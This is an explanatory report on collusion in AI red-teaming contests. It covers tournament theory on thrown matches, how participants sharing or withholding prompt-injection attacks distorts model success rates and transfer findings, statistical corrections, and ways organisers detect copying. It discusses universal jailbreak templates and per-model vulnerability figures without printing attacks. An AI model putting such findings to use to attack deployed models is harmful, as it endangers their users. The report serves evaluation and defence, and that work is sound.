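The same steps work for the other two pairs. They also work in a larger tournament if Ana, Ben and Cara each beat everyone else, because their three chances still can't add up to more than 100%.

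With a $9,000 prize and equal chances, each player can expect $3,000. After the fix, Ben wins $9,000 and Ana gets nothing. He gains $6,000 and she loses $3,000, so any payment from Ben to Ana between those amounts leaves both better off.

Schneider and colleagues prove that in a randomly drawn knockout, two players who fix their match can add at most one-third to their joint chance of winning, and that no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a lower limit. Giving the title to the player with the most wins protects much less against such collusion. If 21 players have ten wins each and the organisers draw lots, any two of them have a joint chance of less than 10%. But if one deliberately loses to the other, the winner of that match has 11 wins and takes the title.

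The knockout's guarantee applies before the players know the draw. With three players, one gets a bye and goes straight to the final. In the example, the player with the bye always wins an honest tournament, so once Ana and Ben learn that Cara has it, they know neither of them can win honestly. If Ana deliberately loses to Ben, he beats Cara in the final, and the pair's chance of winning rises from zero to 100%. Schneider and colleagues point out that knowing the bracket can triple the gain from fixing a match.

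Under any Condorcet-consistent rule, three colluders can sometimes raise their joint chance of winning by at least 40 percentage points, and the figure approaches 50 as the group grows.

These are worst cases, in which the colluders know what the result of every match would be. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (Ding and Weinberg, 2021) studies less predictable matches. If no player wins any match with probability above 1/2 + ε, the best possible limit on a pair's gain is ε/3 + 2ε²/3. When favourites win at most 60% of the time, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 4 percentage points, or $360 on a $9,000 prize. When results are certain, ε is 0.5 and the limit is again one-third.

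A small gain can still be large relative to a pair's original chance of winning. Ding, Li and Wang (2026) note in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* that in a random knockout, a pair with no chance of winning can gain one by fixing a match. They recommend Randomized Death Match, which repeatedly picks two surviving players at random and eliminates the loser. Under this rule, no pair can multiply its chance by more than 1.5, and no other Condorcet-consistent rule has a lower limit.

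Ding and colleagues also compare the pair's gain with what the loser gives up. In the three-player example with equal chances, Ana gives up a one-third chance of the title, and the pair gains the same amount. She may accept this if she cares mostly about money and Ben pays her, but she may refuse if she wants the title on her CV, because he can't transfer that to her.

### What the theory leaves out

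A thrown match in a red-teaming knockout gives the wrong result, as it does in sport, but it can also hide a flaw. The participant loses by withholding attacks that work and, once eliminated, has no reason to submit them later.

Ana could instead give her attacks to Ben. The organisers would then see them, though under the wrong name. This kind of collusion doesn't fit the theory, which assumes that two colluders can change only the result of their own match, because Ben can also use Ana's attacks against later opponents. If Cara would beat both of them in an honest contest, she is unbeaten, and under the theory they can't stop her. In a red-teaming contest, Ben might beat her with their combined attacks, so the pair's chance of winning could rise from zero to nearly 100%. The one-third limit therefore applies to thrown matches in a red-teaming knockout but not to sharing.

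An ordinary leaderboard contest has no matches that a participant could lose on purpose. Everyone attacks the same models, and if Ana submits fewer breaks, Ben's total doesn't rise. At most, she lets him overtake her. If they only swap places, their combined prize money stays the same.

### Several prizes

Most red-teaming contests pay more than one person. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to tournaments with several prizes. Its ranking rule picks a player at random, places everyone who beat her above her and everyone she beat below her, and repeats the process within each group. If the top prize is worth 1 and the others are worth between 0 and 1, no pair can gain more than one-third by fixing its match.

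If the prizes fall by the same amount from each place to the next, down to zero for last place, no group of any size can gain by colluding. In the three-player example, suppose the prizes are $2,000, $1,000 and nothing. With honest play, this method gives each player an average of $1,000, so Ana and Ben can expect $2,000 between them. If Ana loses to Ben on purpose, he comes first, Cara second and Ana last. Ben gets $2,000 and Ana gets nothing, so their total is the same.

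Microsoft's four LLMail-Inject prizes fell in equal steps, but teams below fourth place got nothing. To meet the condition, the steps would have had to continue down to the last team. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, that would mean paying almost everyone and making the difference in prize money between neighbouring places very small.

Evenly spaced prizes also don't stop colluders from gaining in a knockout. In *Extending Randomized Single Elimination Bracket to Multiple Prize Vectors*, an undated student manuscript, Graf, McDowell and Schechter Vera find this for two ways of turning a random knockout into a full ranking. For one method, they prove that a pair can't gain more than half of the top prize. This is weaker evidence than the published results, but it is closer to how a real knockout works.

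### Losing to qualify

A participant can sometimes gain by losing, even without a partner to collude with. According to *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013), this can't happen in a single tournament with a reasonable ranking method, but it can when several tournaments lead to the same final and one competitor qualifies twice, leaving a place to fill.

In their simplest example, four teams play in two tournaments, and the winner of each qualifies. If one team wins both, the spare place goes to the runner-up in the first tournament. Team A has won the first tournament and team B came second. In the second, A and C are competing for first place, and B plays A in the last match. If B wins, C takes first place and B fails to qualify. If B loses, A wins both tournaments and B gets the spare place.

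Lokomotiv Moscow nearly faced this choice in 2012. Under one plausible set of other results, it would have finished sixth in the Russian league whether it won or lost its last match, against Spartak Moscow. A win would have left it out of European competition, while a loss would have lifted Spartak to second, pushed Dynamo Moscow down to third, and freed a European place for Lokomotiv. The scenario depended on Dynamo winning the Russian Cup, but Dynamo lost the final.

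The problem is widespread in sport. *Misaligned incentives in sports* (2024) summarises Dagaev and Sonin's conditions for it. A system has the problem if at least two leagues award places. It also has the problem if one league and at least one knockout cup award them, unless the organisers always fill vacant places from the league.

Online qualifiers for a red-teaming final could give a participant a reason to help a rival, depending on the scoring. Suppose two qualifiers each send their winner to the final, and if the same person wins both, the spare place goes to the runner-up in the first. Ana won the first qualifier and Ben came second. In the second, Ana leads Cara by 4,000 points, and Ben is too far behind to win. Ben will reach the final only if Ana wins again, so he would benefit from sharing his findings with her.

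Ben then finds an attack that solves a level only Ana has solved. If the contest uses LLMail-Inject's scoring, submitting it would cut Ana's points for that level from 34,000 to 28,900. Cara would overtake her and win the second qualifier, and Ben would miss the final. He therefore keeps the attack to himself, Ana wins again, and he gets the spare place.

If each level were worth a fixed number of points, Ben's submission wouldn't affect Ana's score, and he would have no reason to withhold it. But he would still want her to beat Cara, and could help by giving her an attack.

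## How do sharing and withholding distort conclusions about models?

Organisers draw conclusions from the attacks participants choose to submit. Sharing can make one discovery appear in the data many times, and withholding can make a model look safer than it is. The best public data for estimating the size of these effects come from the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026. The published results don't include how many participants shared or withheld attacks, so the examples of both here are hypothetical.

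### Results for 13 models

The contest's 464 participants succeeded in 3.2% of their 271,588 chats, which include chats they never submitted for judging. They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600 chats, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking fell between them at 4.8%, as did two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 target behaviours in the two main waves, but Opus 4.5 on only 13.

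The largest of these gaps probably reflect real differences between the models, since Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it, and the models' ranking changed little during the contest. A tip that a certain model was weak meant little to a friend who saw that model under a different random pseudonym, but the text of an attack is useful whatever the model is called.

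### Transfer and universal attacks

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to test transfer, which is whether an attack written for one model works on another. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest model once the models faced nearly the same attacks.

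Attacks mostly transferred in one direction. The 44 attacks taken from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks taken from Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. The set also favours the robust models, since it contains 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus 4.5.

Nearly 2,000 people took part in the 2025 agent challenge, which covered 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern in that contest, where attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou put the transfer rate at 15–50%, depending on the model.

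Both studies also looked for universal attacks, which work on many models and target behaviours with only small changes. They used software to convert each attack into numbers representing its meaning, then grouped attacks with very similar numbers. The 2025 study used a similarity threshold of 0.9 and required each group to cover at least five behaviours and two models. The 2026 study used a threshold of 0.8 and a minimum of three behaviours, so the two studies' group counts can't be compared.

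One template from 2025 worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B. The largest of the five groups in 2026 had 63 attacks, covering 21 behaviours and nine models. CAISI suggests that such attacks may exploit instruction-following weaknesses that many models share.

One participant wrote all 63 attacks in that group. Three of the other four groups also came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the fifth. Most of the repetition in these groups therefore came from individuals reusing their own ideas. The nine people may have shared an attack, or they may have started from the same well-known trick.

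### What remains after removing exact copies

All the published figures leave out exact copies. Dziemian and colleagues computed an MD5 hash of each attack, a short code that changes if even one character does, and dropped repeats with the same hash, model and behaviour. This doesn't remove an attack copied from a friend if someone has changed a name in it or added a sentence at the end.

Sharing an attack that works on every model can make the models look more alike. Suppose a participant gives ten others an attack that works on Opus 4.5 for three behaviours, and each of them rewords it and succeeds every time. Opus 4.5 had about 60 successes in 12,000 chats, so 30 more would raise its rate from 0.5% to about 0.75%, although nobody had discovered anything new. If the same people also scored 30 successes on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its rate would rise only from 8.5% to 8.6%. The ratio of Gemini's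 rate to Opus's would fall from 17 to less than 12.

Reworded copies can also crowd out other attacks in later tests. For the transfer tests, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and behaviour. Suppose a pair has ten different attacks, and sharing adds 30 rewordings of one of them. A random sample of nine would contain, on average, only about two of the other nine attacks.

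The same problem affects estimates of what an attack costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides the money spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, and warns that this average doesn't separate distinct jailbreaks from minor variants. If $10,000 buys ten jailbreaks, the average cost is $1,000. Adding ten rewordings that cost almost nothing would halve that average, but the first jailbreak would be just as expensive to find.

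Organisers could merge similar attacks as well as identical ones, but they would have to decide how similar attacks must be to count as one. A low threshold would merge ideas that two people had independently, and a high one would miss copies that had been thoroughly reworded. Dziemian and colleagues faced this problem when ranking attack strategies. Some participants had used one strategy repeatedly, which skewed the ranking, but the researchers left the data unchanged because it wasn't clear how to correct for this.

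### How many independent attempts are there?

The overall success rate was 3.2% across 271,588 chats, but one person's chats tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same skill and favourite techniques. The margin of error is therefore larger than the roughly 0.07 percentage points calculated by treating every chat as an independent test.

Statisticians express the resulting loss of precision as a design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's work on surveys in 1965 and applies it to texts written by the same person. If each participant makes m chats, and the correlation between the results of one person's chats is ρ, the design effect is

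1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of chats by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent chats that would be equally informative. The average participant made about 585 chats, so if ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 584 × 0.05, or about 30. The effective sample size is then about 9,000, and the margin of error grows to about 0.36 points.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the effective sample size depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.01 would give about 40,000, and one of 0.1 would give about 4,600.

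The formula also requires everyone to have made the same number of chats, but the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 chats each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. For unequal groups, m should be the average group size weighted by chats, which here is about 4,200. With ρ still at 0.05, the effective sample falls to about 1,300, and it would be smaller if a few of the top 50 were much more active than the rest.

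Sharing reduces the effective sample further because it makes different people's chats similar, as well as chats by the same person. If all participants had equal numbers of chats and each swapped so many attacks with one partner that the pair's chats were as alike as one person's, there would be 232 independent pairs instead of 464 independent people. The effective sample would then drop from about 9,000 to 4,600. Real sharing would probably be less complete, but some groups might be larger than two.

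Kaur (2026) takes a stricter view in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. A second trial has to start with nothing carried over from the first. On this view, the contest provided at most 464 independent trials across all its models combined, and a participant who started with a friend's attack didn't provide a separate one.

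An organiser who has the chat logs doesn't need to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate a clustered standard error from the data. This matches the ordinary standard error if the results within each group are unrelated, and counts each group as one observation if they are all the same. But the method assumes that the groups are independent, so if participants secretly share findings, an organiser who groups the chats by participant will still report too small a margin of error.

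### Estimating the flaws nobody reported

Organisers may also want to know how many flaws remain undiscovered. They can estimate this from the overlap between two participants' findings. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose Ana finds 40 flaws, Ben finds 30, and 12 are common to both. Ana has found 12 of Ben's 30, or 40%. If she has found 40% of all flaws as well, there must be

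40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The organisers know of 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12) and would estimate that 42 remain. Sharing and withholding can greatly change this estimate, even if the organisers end up with the same 58 flaws.

| What happens | Ana submits | Ben submits | In common | Estimated total | Different flaws submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing or withholding | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 58 |
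| Ana passes Ben ten more flaws | 40 | 40 | 22 | 73 | 58 |
| Ben withholds six that both found | 40 | 24 | 6 | 160 | 58 |
| Ben withholds six that only he found | 40 | 24 | 12 | 80 | 52 |
| Ben withholds a third of his findings at random | 40 | 20 | 8 | 100 | 52 |

If Ana passes Ben ten flaws, the organisers would see two people finding many of the same flaws and conclude that only 15 remain. If Ben withholds six flaws that Ana also found, perhaps because he expects them to earn little, the organisers would think that 102 remain.

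If Ben withholds flaws at random, the organisers lose findings but the estimate doesn't change. Withholding the flaws that only he found is worse for them, because they lose six findings and also become more confident that they have found nearly everything.

Even without sharing or withholding, the estimate depends on Ana and Ben searching independently, no flaws appearing or disappearing while they search, and every flaw being equally easy to find. The organisers must also be able to tell when two attacks exploit the same flaw. If they mistook six of the 12 flaws that both found for different ones because the attacks were worded differently, they would estimate 200 flaws instead of 100.

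The assumption of equal difficulty is the least realistic. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 20 easy and 80 hard. Ana and Ben each have a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average they find 26 each, with 17 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 40. Because they both find most of the easy flaws, their search looks far more thorough than it was. With numbers this small, luck alone can also move an estimate of 100 up or down by about 20.

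*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses another method, the Good-Turing estimator, as a baseline for estimating the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 200 successful attacks include 30 kinds seen only once, the next success has an estimated 15% chance of being a new kind. If friends submit copies of ten of those 30, the estimate falls to 20 out of 210, or about 9.5%.

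A cautious organiser would add a margin for chance. With 200 observations, the formula's 95% upper limit is 36 percentage points above the estimate, so a small contest can't rule out a large number of undiscovered flaws even if everyone is honest.

### Finding flaws

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using red teaming to measure models and using it as an "existence proof" of a flaw. Sharing doesn't weaken such a proof, and if a friend rewords a shared attack, the new version can help by showing the developer that blocking the original text isn't enough. The main drawback is that the friend might have spent that time looking for something else.

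Withholding directly harms discovery, and one person's decision can have a large effect. If the participant who wrote the template behind the largest group of universal attacks had kept it secret, Dziemian and colleagues would have lost all 63 attacks in that group. Losing attacks on the most robust models would be especially harmful, because those attacks transferred best and were few. Participants also have the most reason to save them.

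Withholding also makes it harder to interpret a lack of successes. Participants recorded no success against Opus 4.5 on 24 of the 37 behaviours. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find and submit an attack on a behaviour where the model was weak.

Kaur gives an illustrative case in which a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If every success is reported, the campaign is nine times as likely to report nothing when the model is acceptable as when it is unsafe. If half of the people who succeed withhold the attack, the campaign reports nothing 95% of the time for an acceptable model and 55% of the time for an unsafe one, so the ratio falls to about 1.7.

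### Comparing models

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable things. They discuss a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, and the other had one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

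Sharing can cause a similar mismatch. If the people attacking one model pool their findings while those attacking another work alone, the first model's rate measures how well it resists a team, and the second's measures how well it resists individuals. The comparison is less distorted if everyone shares equally and the attacks work equally well on both models.

Withholding lowers a measured success rate in the same way as a judge that misses successes. A chat with a working attack that nobody submits stays in the total but counts as a failure. About 204,000 chats in the 2026 study never went to a judge. If 1% of them contained a working attack, the overall rate would have been 3.9% instead of 3.2%.

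Withholding distorts comparisons between models most when participants withhold a larger share of their attacks on some models than on others. Suppose attacks succeed in 1% of chats with a robust model and 2% of chats with a weaker one. Participants expect successful attacks on the robust model to be valuable later, so they submit only half of them, but they submit 90% of their successful attacks on the weaker model. The recorded rates are then 0.5% and 1.8%, which makes the weaker model look 3.6 times as vulnerable as the robust one when it is only twice as vulnerable.

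Judging errors can distort results just as much. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the recorded attack success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. In practice, human reviewers for *AI Security Leaderboard* found that its automatic judge had missed 21 of 85 successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A gap between two models therefore doesn't prove that participants shared or withheld anything.

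Small gaps may also be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were 0.3 percentage points apart. The contest averaged about 20,900 chats per model, so if every chat were independent, that gap would be nearly three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. But with about 145 attackers per model and a correlation of 0.05 between chats by the same attacker, the gap would be about equal to its standard error, and chance could easily explain it.

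That second calculation assumes that different people attacked the two models. If the same people attacked both equally hard, their skill would affect both rates and largely cancel out. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study in which four language models answered the same 120 prompts, notes that correcting for groups of related answers would make comparisons between the models look less precise than they are. The Arena falls between these two cases, because participants chose which models to attack and how often, and fewer than a third of them attacked a typical model.

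### Measuring progress

Withholding can make a new model look weaker than the one it replaced, even if it is stronger. Suppose 10,000 chats with the old model produce 300 successful attacks, a rate of 3.0%. If participants submit them all, the developer fixes many of the flaws, and attacks on the new model succeed 240 times in another 10,000 chats, or 2.4%.

Now suppose participants withhold 60 of the first 300 successes for the next contest. The old model's recorded rate is then 2.4% instead of 3.0%. The developer can't fix flaws it doesn't know about, so 48 of the withheld attacks also work on the new model, and its rate is about 2.9%. The model appears to have worsened from 2.4% to 2.9%, when it actually improved from 3.0% to 2.9%. Withholding also made the new model worse than it would have been if the developer had seen those 60 attacks earlier.

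A model that enters a contest late can have a similar disadvantage even if no one withholds anything, because participants have already refined their attacks on other models. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated its attack success rate. In the 2026 study, GPT-5.1 joined for the second main wave, so all the attacks on it came from people who could have practised on the other models for a week.

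Sharing can distort a trend too. If participants get to know one another between two contests and start swapping attacks, the success rate may rise even though the models haven't changed.

Changes to the contest itself can have a much larger effect. Indirect prompt injections had an average success rate of 27.1% in the 2025 challenge and an overall rate of 3.2% in the 2026 study. This difference doesn't show that models became eight times safer, because the 2025 study divided successes by user sessions and the 2026 study divided them by chats. The later contest also had different models and scenarios, and in nearly all of the scenarios an attack had to both work and stay hidden from the user.

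Even within the 2025 challenge, the success rate depends heavily on the unit used. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7% for direct and indirect attacks together, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. In his talk, Zou described the result as one violation in 25 chats, or 4%.

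## How common is collusion, and can it be detected?

Nobody outside the organisers knows how common collusion is in AI red-teaming competitions. No organiser appears to have published a count of participants who shared attacks or opened extra accounts, and there seems to be no documented case of collusion in these contests.

Organisers have had the data to look for collusion. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) analyses 461,640 submissions to Microsoft's email contest, each with a team number and a time, but its main results don't include a count of rule violations. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) uses similar logs from a ten-day contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box to study difficulty and skill. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that cheating is rare, because organisers who never look for it have nothing to report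 and those who find it have little reason to publicise it.

Results tables and participants' accounts don't settle the question either. In Gray Swan's final table for the 2025 agent challenge, five people tied for the top score of 924 breaks, but they could have done so without colluding if they had all run out of targets. A competitor who came 31st in a Gray Swan contest writes in *Gray Swan AI* that the best part was neither the jailbreaks nor the points, and praises the community. Competitors who get on well have more chances to share attacks, but this isn't evidence that they share them.

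### A game that allowed copying

The closest evidence on AI attacks comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guarded an account with instructions to a language model and tried to get past other players' instructions. Players could read every attack on their own account. *Tensor Trust* (2023) reports that the game's designers expected players to reuse successful attacks, and that attack strategies spread through the game in waves.

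*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how often players reused attacks that had beaten them. After an attack broke a player's defence, that player used the same text against somebody else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was 0.03% for attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but never reached that player. Most copying of successful attacks happened within a day. Attackers had received the text before first using it in 8.9% of the attacks studied, but in 23.2% of those that made the model grant access directly.

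People therefore copy working attacks quickly when the rules allow it and they can see the text in the game. In the Arena, participants see a rival's attack only if someone shows it to them, and they could lose the prize money for using it. The Tensor Trust figures don't measure how many people would copy under those conditions.

### PicoCTF 2014

The best count of forbidden sharing comes from PicoCTF 2014, a 12-day capture-the-flag contest for school students with 3,185 eligible teams. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, describes how they measured the sharing.

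Ten of the 66 challenges came in 100 versions each, with a different flag for each version, and the platform assigned the versions at random. If a team entered the flag for a different version, Burket and colleagues counted the flag as shared. Teams submitted 127,412 flags to these ten challenges, and 1,081 of them, about 0.8%, met that definition. Some teams entered a wrong flag repeatedly, and counting each team once per challenge leaves 530 cases across 460 teams, or 14% of all teams.

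The 0.8% figure understates how common sharing was, because most submitted flags were wrong guesses. Only 16,604 were correct, and 530 cases is about 3% of that number. None of the 460 teams won prize money, but that may be because the organisers decided not to pay teams that had shared flags. In 68% of cases, the team later solved the challenge itself.

Sharing also depended on how easy a flag was to pass on. An easy challenge with a flag more than 40 characters long produced three cases, while one whose flag was a Disney song title produced 165. Burket and colleagues suspect word of mouth, because teams that submitted a shared title were four times as likely as other teams to type it with spaces, which the decoded message didn't contain. But a team guessing Disney songs would also type spaces, and might guess the answer to another version of the challenge by luck.

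Burket and colleagues found a likely source for about three-quarters of the cases. In most of these, the source was another team at the same school, and in the rest it was flags that someone had posted online. One player had put his solutions on YouTube, and people answering a student's question on a programming forum revealed another flag. Some cases involved no sharing between people, because a few students had played in class, formed a new team after school and re-entered flags they had found themselves.

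This detection method misses the roughly 1% of copied flags that pass between two teams with the same version. More importantly, it can't detect shared techniques, which are usually the valuable part in AI red-teaming. If Ana's team explains how to solve a challenge, Ben's team can work out its own flag, which looks the same as one found without help.

### BYUCTF 2026

One of the organisers of BYUCTF, a contest run by students at Brigham Young University, reports in camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026) that they banned the first 21 teams, then another seven before they had found two clean ones, and 65 in total before they had a top ten. If they went straight down the ranking, they banned 65 of the first 75 teams, or 87%.

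The 65 teams include those caught using AI to solve challenges, which the contest also banned, so the figure isn't a rate of collusion. Apart from AI use, by far the most common offence the organisers detected was registering a second team to get extra guesses, since some challenges asked players to find answers in public information and limited how many they could submit. The organisers also mention flag sharing, but it was evidently less common. In the vast majority of banned teams, only one member had broken the rules.

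The figure also depends on how hard the organisers looked. They had disqualified very few teams in 2025, and the organiser admits, "Maybe we just weren't looking". RITSEC's count of teams disqualified for using AI has the same limitation. The contest's challenges lead says in sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026) that the organisers mainly checked the top of the leaderboard, and would have disqualified many more teams if they could have checked further down.

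Neither PicoCTF's 0.8% nor BYUCTF's 65 teams can be used to estimate the rate of collusion in AI red-teaming. PicoCTF's players were mostly beginners, many of whom sat in the same classroom as a rival team, and Burket and colleagues suspect that sharing in other contests is concentrated among fewer teams. Anyone who submits a shared flag also gets full points, whereas a shared jailbreak may fail on the second try or need rewriting for another target. But a jailbreak that does transfer can earn its recipient breaks on many models. BYUCTF's total mainly shows what can happen when a contest bans a tool that many entrants already use. Some Gray Swan contests allow that tool, so using it there wouldn't be an offence.

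### What organisers can look for

Matching text is the most obvious sign of copying. A jailbreak has no unique flag, but two people are unlikely to write the same long message independently. Chen and colleagues counted an attack in Tensor Trust as reused only if its text matched an earlier attack, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Of the reused attacks, 64% matched the original character for character.

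To find edited copies, they broke each attack into overlapping five-character strings and divided the number of strings two attacks shared by the number that appeared in either. An attack joined an earlier attack's group if their estimated score was at least 0.6. A research assistant, who didn't know how the pairs had been chosen, judged that 98% of 130 pairs from the same groups used the same technique and that all of them read as edited copies. But the assistant also saw edited copies in all 30 pairs that a threshold of 0.5 would have grouped and 0.6 kept apart, so the 0.6 threshold misses some copies.

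Software can also look for paraphrases. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, Microsoft blocked attacks from the first phase and reworded versions of them. It generated paraphrases of known attacks and used them to set a similarity threshold for each sentence. Microsoft did this to obtain new attacks, but an organiser could use the same method to compare different participants' submissions.

Text matching can't detect advice that teams give each other. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), a contest in which some teams write software and others attack it, the organisers used automated tools and judges to find teams with the same code. They didn't know how to tell whether two teams had privately given each other feedback before submitting.

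Timing can support a suspicion of collusion. When PicoCTF teams shared a flag with another team at their school, about a third of the copies arrived within minutes of the original. But a quick success is poor evidence by itself. In Bozdemir and colleagues' contest, 158 of the 217 active teams solved their first challenge within an hour of opening one, and the median time was about 19 minutes. The number of attempts is no more reliable, because it varies widely. In LLMail-Inject, teams that beat a defence that used a language model to screen emails made an average of 506 submissions first, with a standard deviation of 948. Some needed very few, perhaps because they had already written the attack for an earlier level.

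Links between accounts, such as shared payment details or devices, may show that one person is using two names, but they may also come from a couple, two flatmates or an ordinary team. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes an AI-agent contest in which teams competed but the platform recorded individual accounts. It reports that 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one username, and that four of the 11 ranked teams used different accounts in different tracks.

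An organiser who finds some duplicate accounts still doesn't know how many there are. *SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), a contest in detecting food hazards, allowed one submission per user, and some participants registered several accounts to get round the limit. The organisers left suspicious accounts in the results because they thought identifying all of them would be impractical and would probably push people towards more covert methods.

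Giving participants different versions of a task provides stronger evidence. One leaked PicoCTF flag narrowed the source to about 32 teams, and a second leaked flag from the same team would usually have identified it. An AI contest could give each participant a different customer name or account number in the same scenario. Submitting an attack that mentions another participant's customer would then suggest copying. This works only for attacks that mention such details, and the versions have to be equally hard. PicoCTF's organisers accidentally made one version of a decryption challenge trivial, because its random key left the message unencrypted.

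Chat logs can show how an attack developed, so they are much better evidence that an entrant wrote it than that they copied it. If Ana's log contains 40 failed attempts that gradually turn into the winning message, she very probably wrote it herself. If Ben's log contains only the finished message, he may have received it from Ana, but he may also have written it in a text editor or brought it from an earlier contest.

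Interviews can help with doubtful cases. RITSEC's organisers asked teams they suspected to explain their solutions, and found that honest teams did so enthusiastically and often had opinions about the challenge. In its eCTF, MITRE requires every team to describe the attack behind each flag it captures, in enough detail for the defender to fix the weakness, and may remove the points if the team doesn't.

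Explaining a jailbreak is harder, because even its author may not know why one wording worked and another failed. A fairer question would be what she tried first and what she changed.

The LakeCTF organisers acknowledge in *The no-LLM policy* that they can't fully enforce a ban on AI, and that the same is true of long-standing bans on flag sharing and outside help. They still want these rules because teams can agree to play by them.

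### Similar attacks from people who never met

Two participants may submit similar attacks because both started from the same published jailbreak. Bozdemir and colleagues attribute the high success rates on their easier challenges to widely known techniques.

One source can produce many matching attacks. In Tensor Trust, a single role-play text reached 302 players, and 38 of them used it against others within a week. Those 38 players form 703 pairs with identical attacks, though any two of them may never have communicated. In a contest that forbids sharing, software that compared participants' texts would flag all 703 pairs, even if everyone had found the text on a public website. Organisers should therefore compare attacks with public collections before they compare participants with each other.

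AI assistants can have the same effect without a published text. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 families of techniques, then write 500 new attacks from the resulting instructions. Ninety of these worked on a smaller model. Two participants who asked the same assistant for help with the same target could easily get similarly worded attacks from the same family. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in a competition.

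The best evidence so far is indirect. Most of the teams that RITSEC's organisers questioned sent back similar, immaculately formatted explanations, and their scripts still printed messages in a way characteristic of an AI model. The organisers took this as a sign of AI use, which their rules forbade. In a contest that allows AI help, such similarity is no reason to suspect collusion. An organiser could ask several AI assistants to write attacks for each target, measure how similar those attacks are, and ignore matches between participants that are no closer than the matches between assistants.

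### Why most flagged people may be innocent

If few people cheat, even a fairly accurate test will flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 2% of 1,000 participants share attacks, and a test catches 80% of those who share but also flags 5% of those who don't. It catches 16 of the 20 guilty people and flags 49 of the 980 innocent ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged people, or about 25%, are guilty.

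The table shows how this changes with the share of guilty participants and the false-alarm rate. The test catches 80% of guilty participants in every row.

| Participants who share | False-alarm rate | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 14% | 5% | 112 | 43 | 72% |

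The last row borrows PicoCTF's share of teams. Since nobody knows the true share for AI red-teaming, an organiser can't tell which row applies.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the organiser interviews all 65 flagged people, and the interviews have the same error rates as the first test, about 13 guilty people and two or three innocent ones remain under suspicion, so about 84% of the remaining suspects are guilty. But if the first test flagged people for using a public jailbreak, comparing their texts again with different software will probably flag the same people.

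Comparing everyone with everyone else makes false alarms more likely. A contest with 1,000 participants has 499,500 possible pairs. Even if only one innocent pair in 10,000 looks suspiciously alike, the software will flag about 50 innocent pairs.

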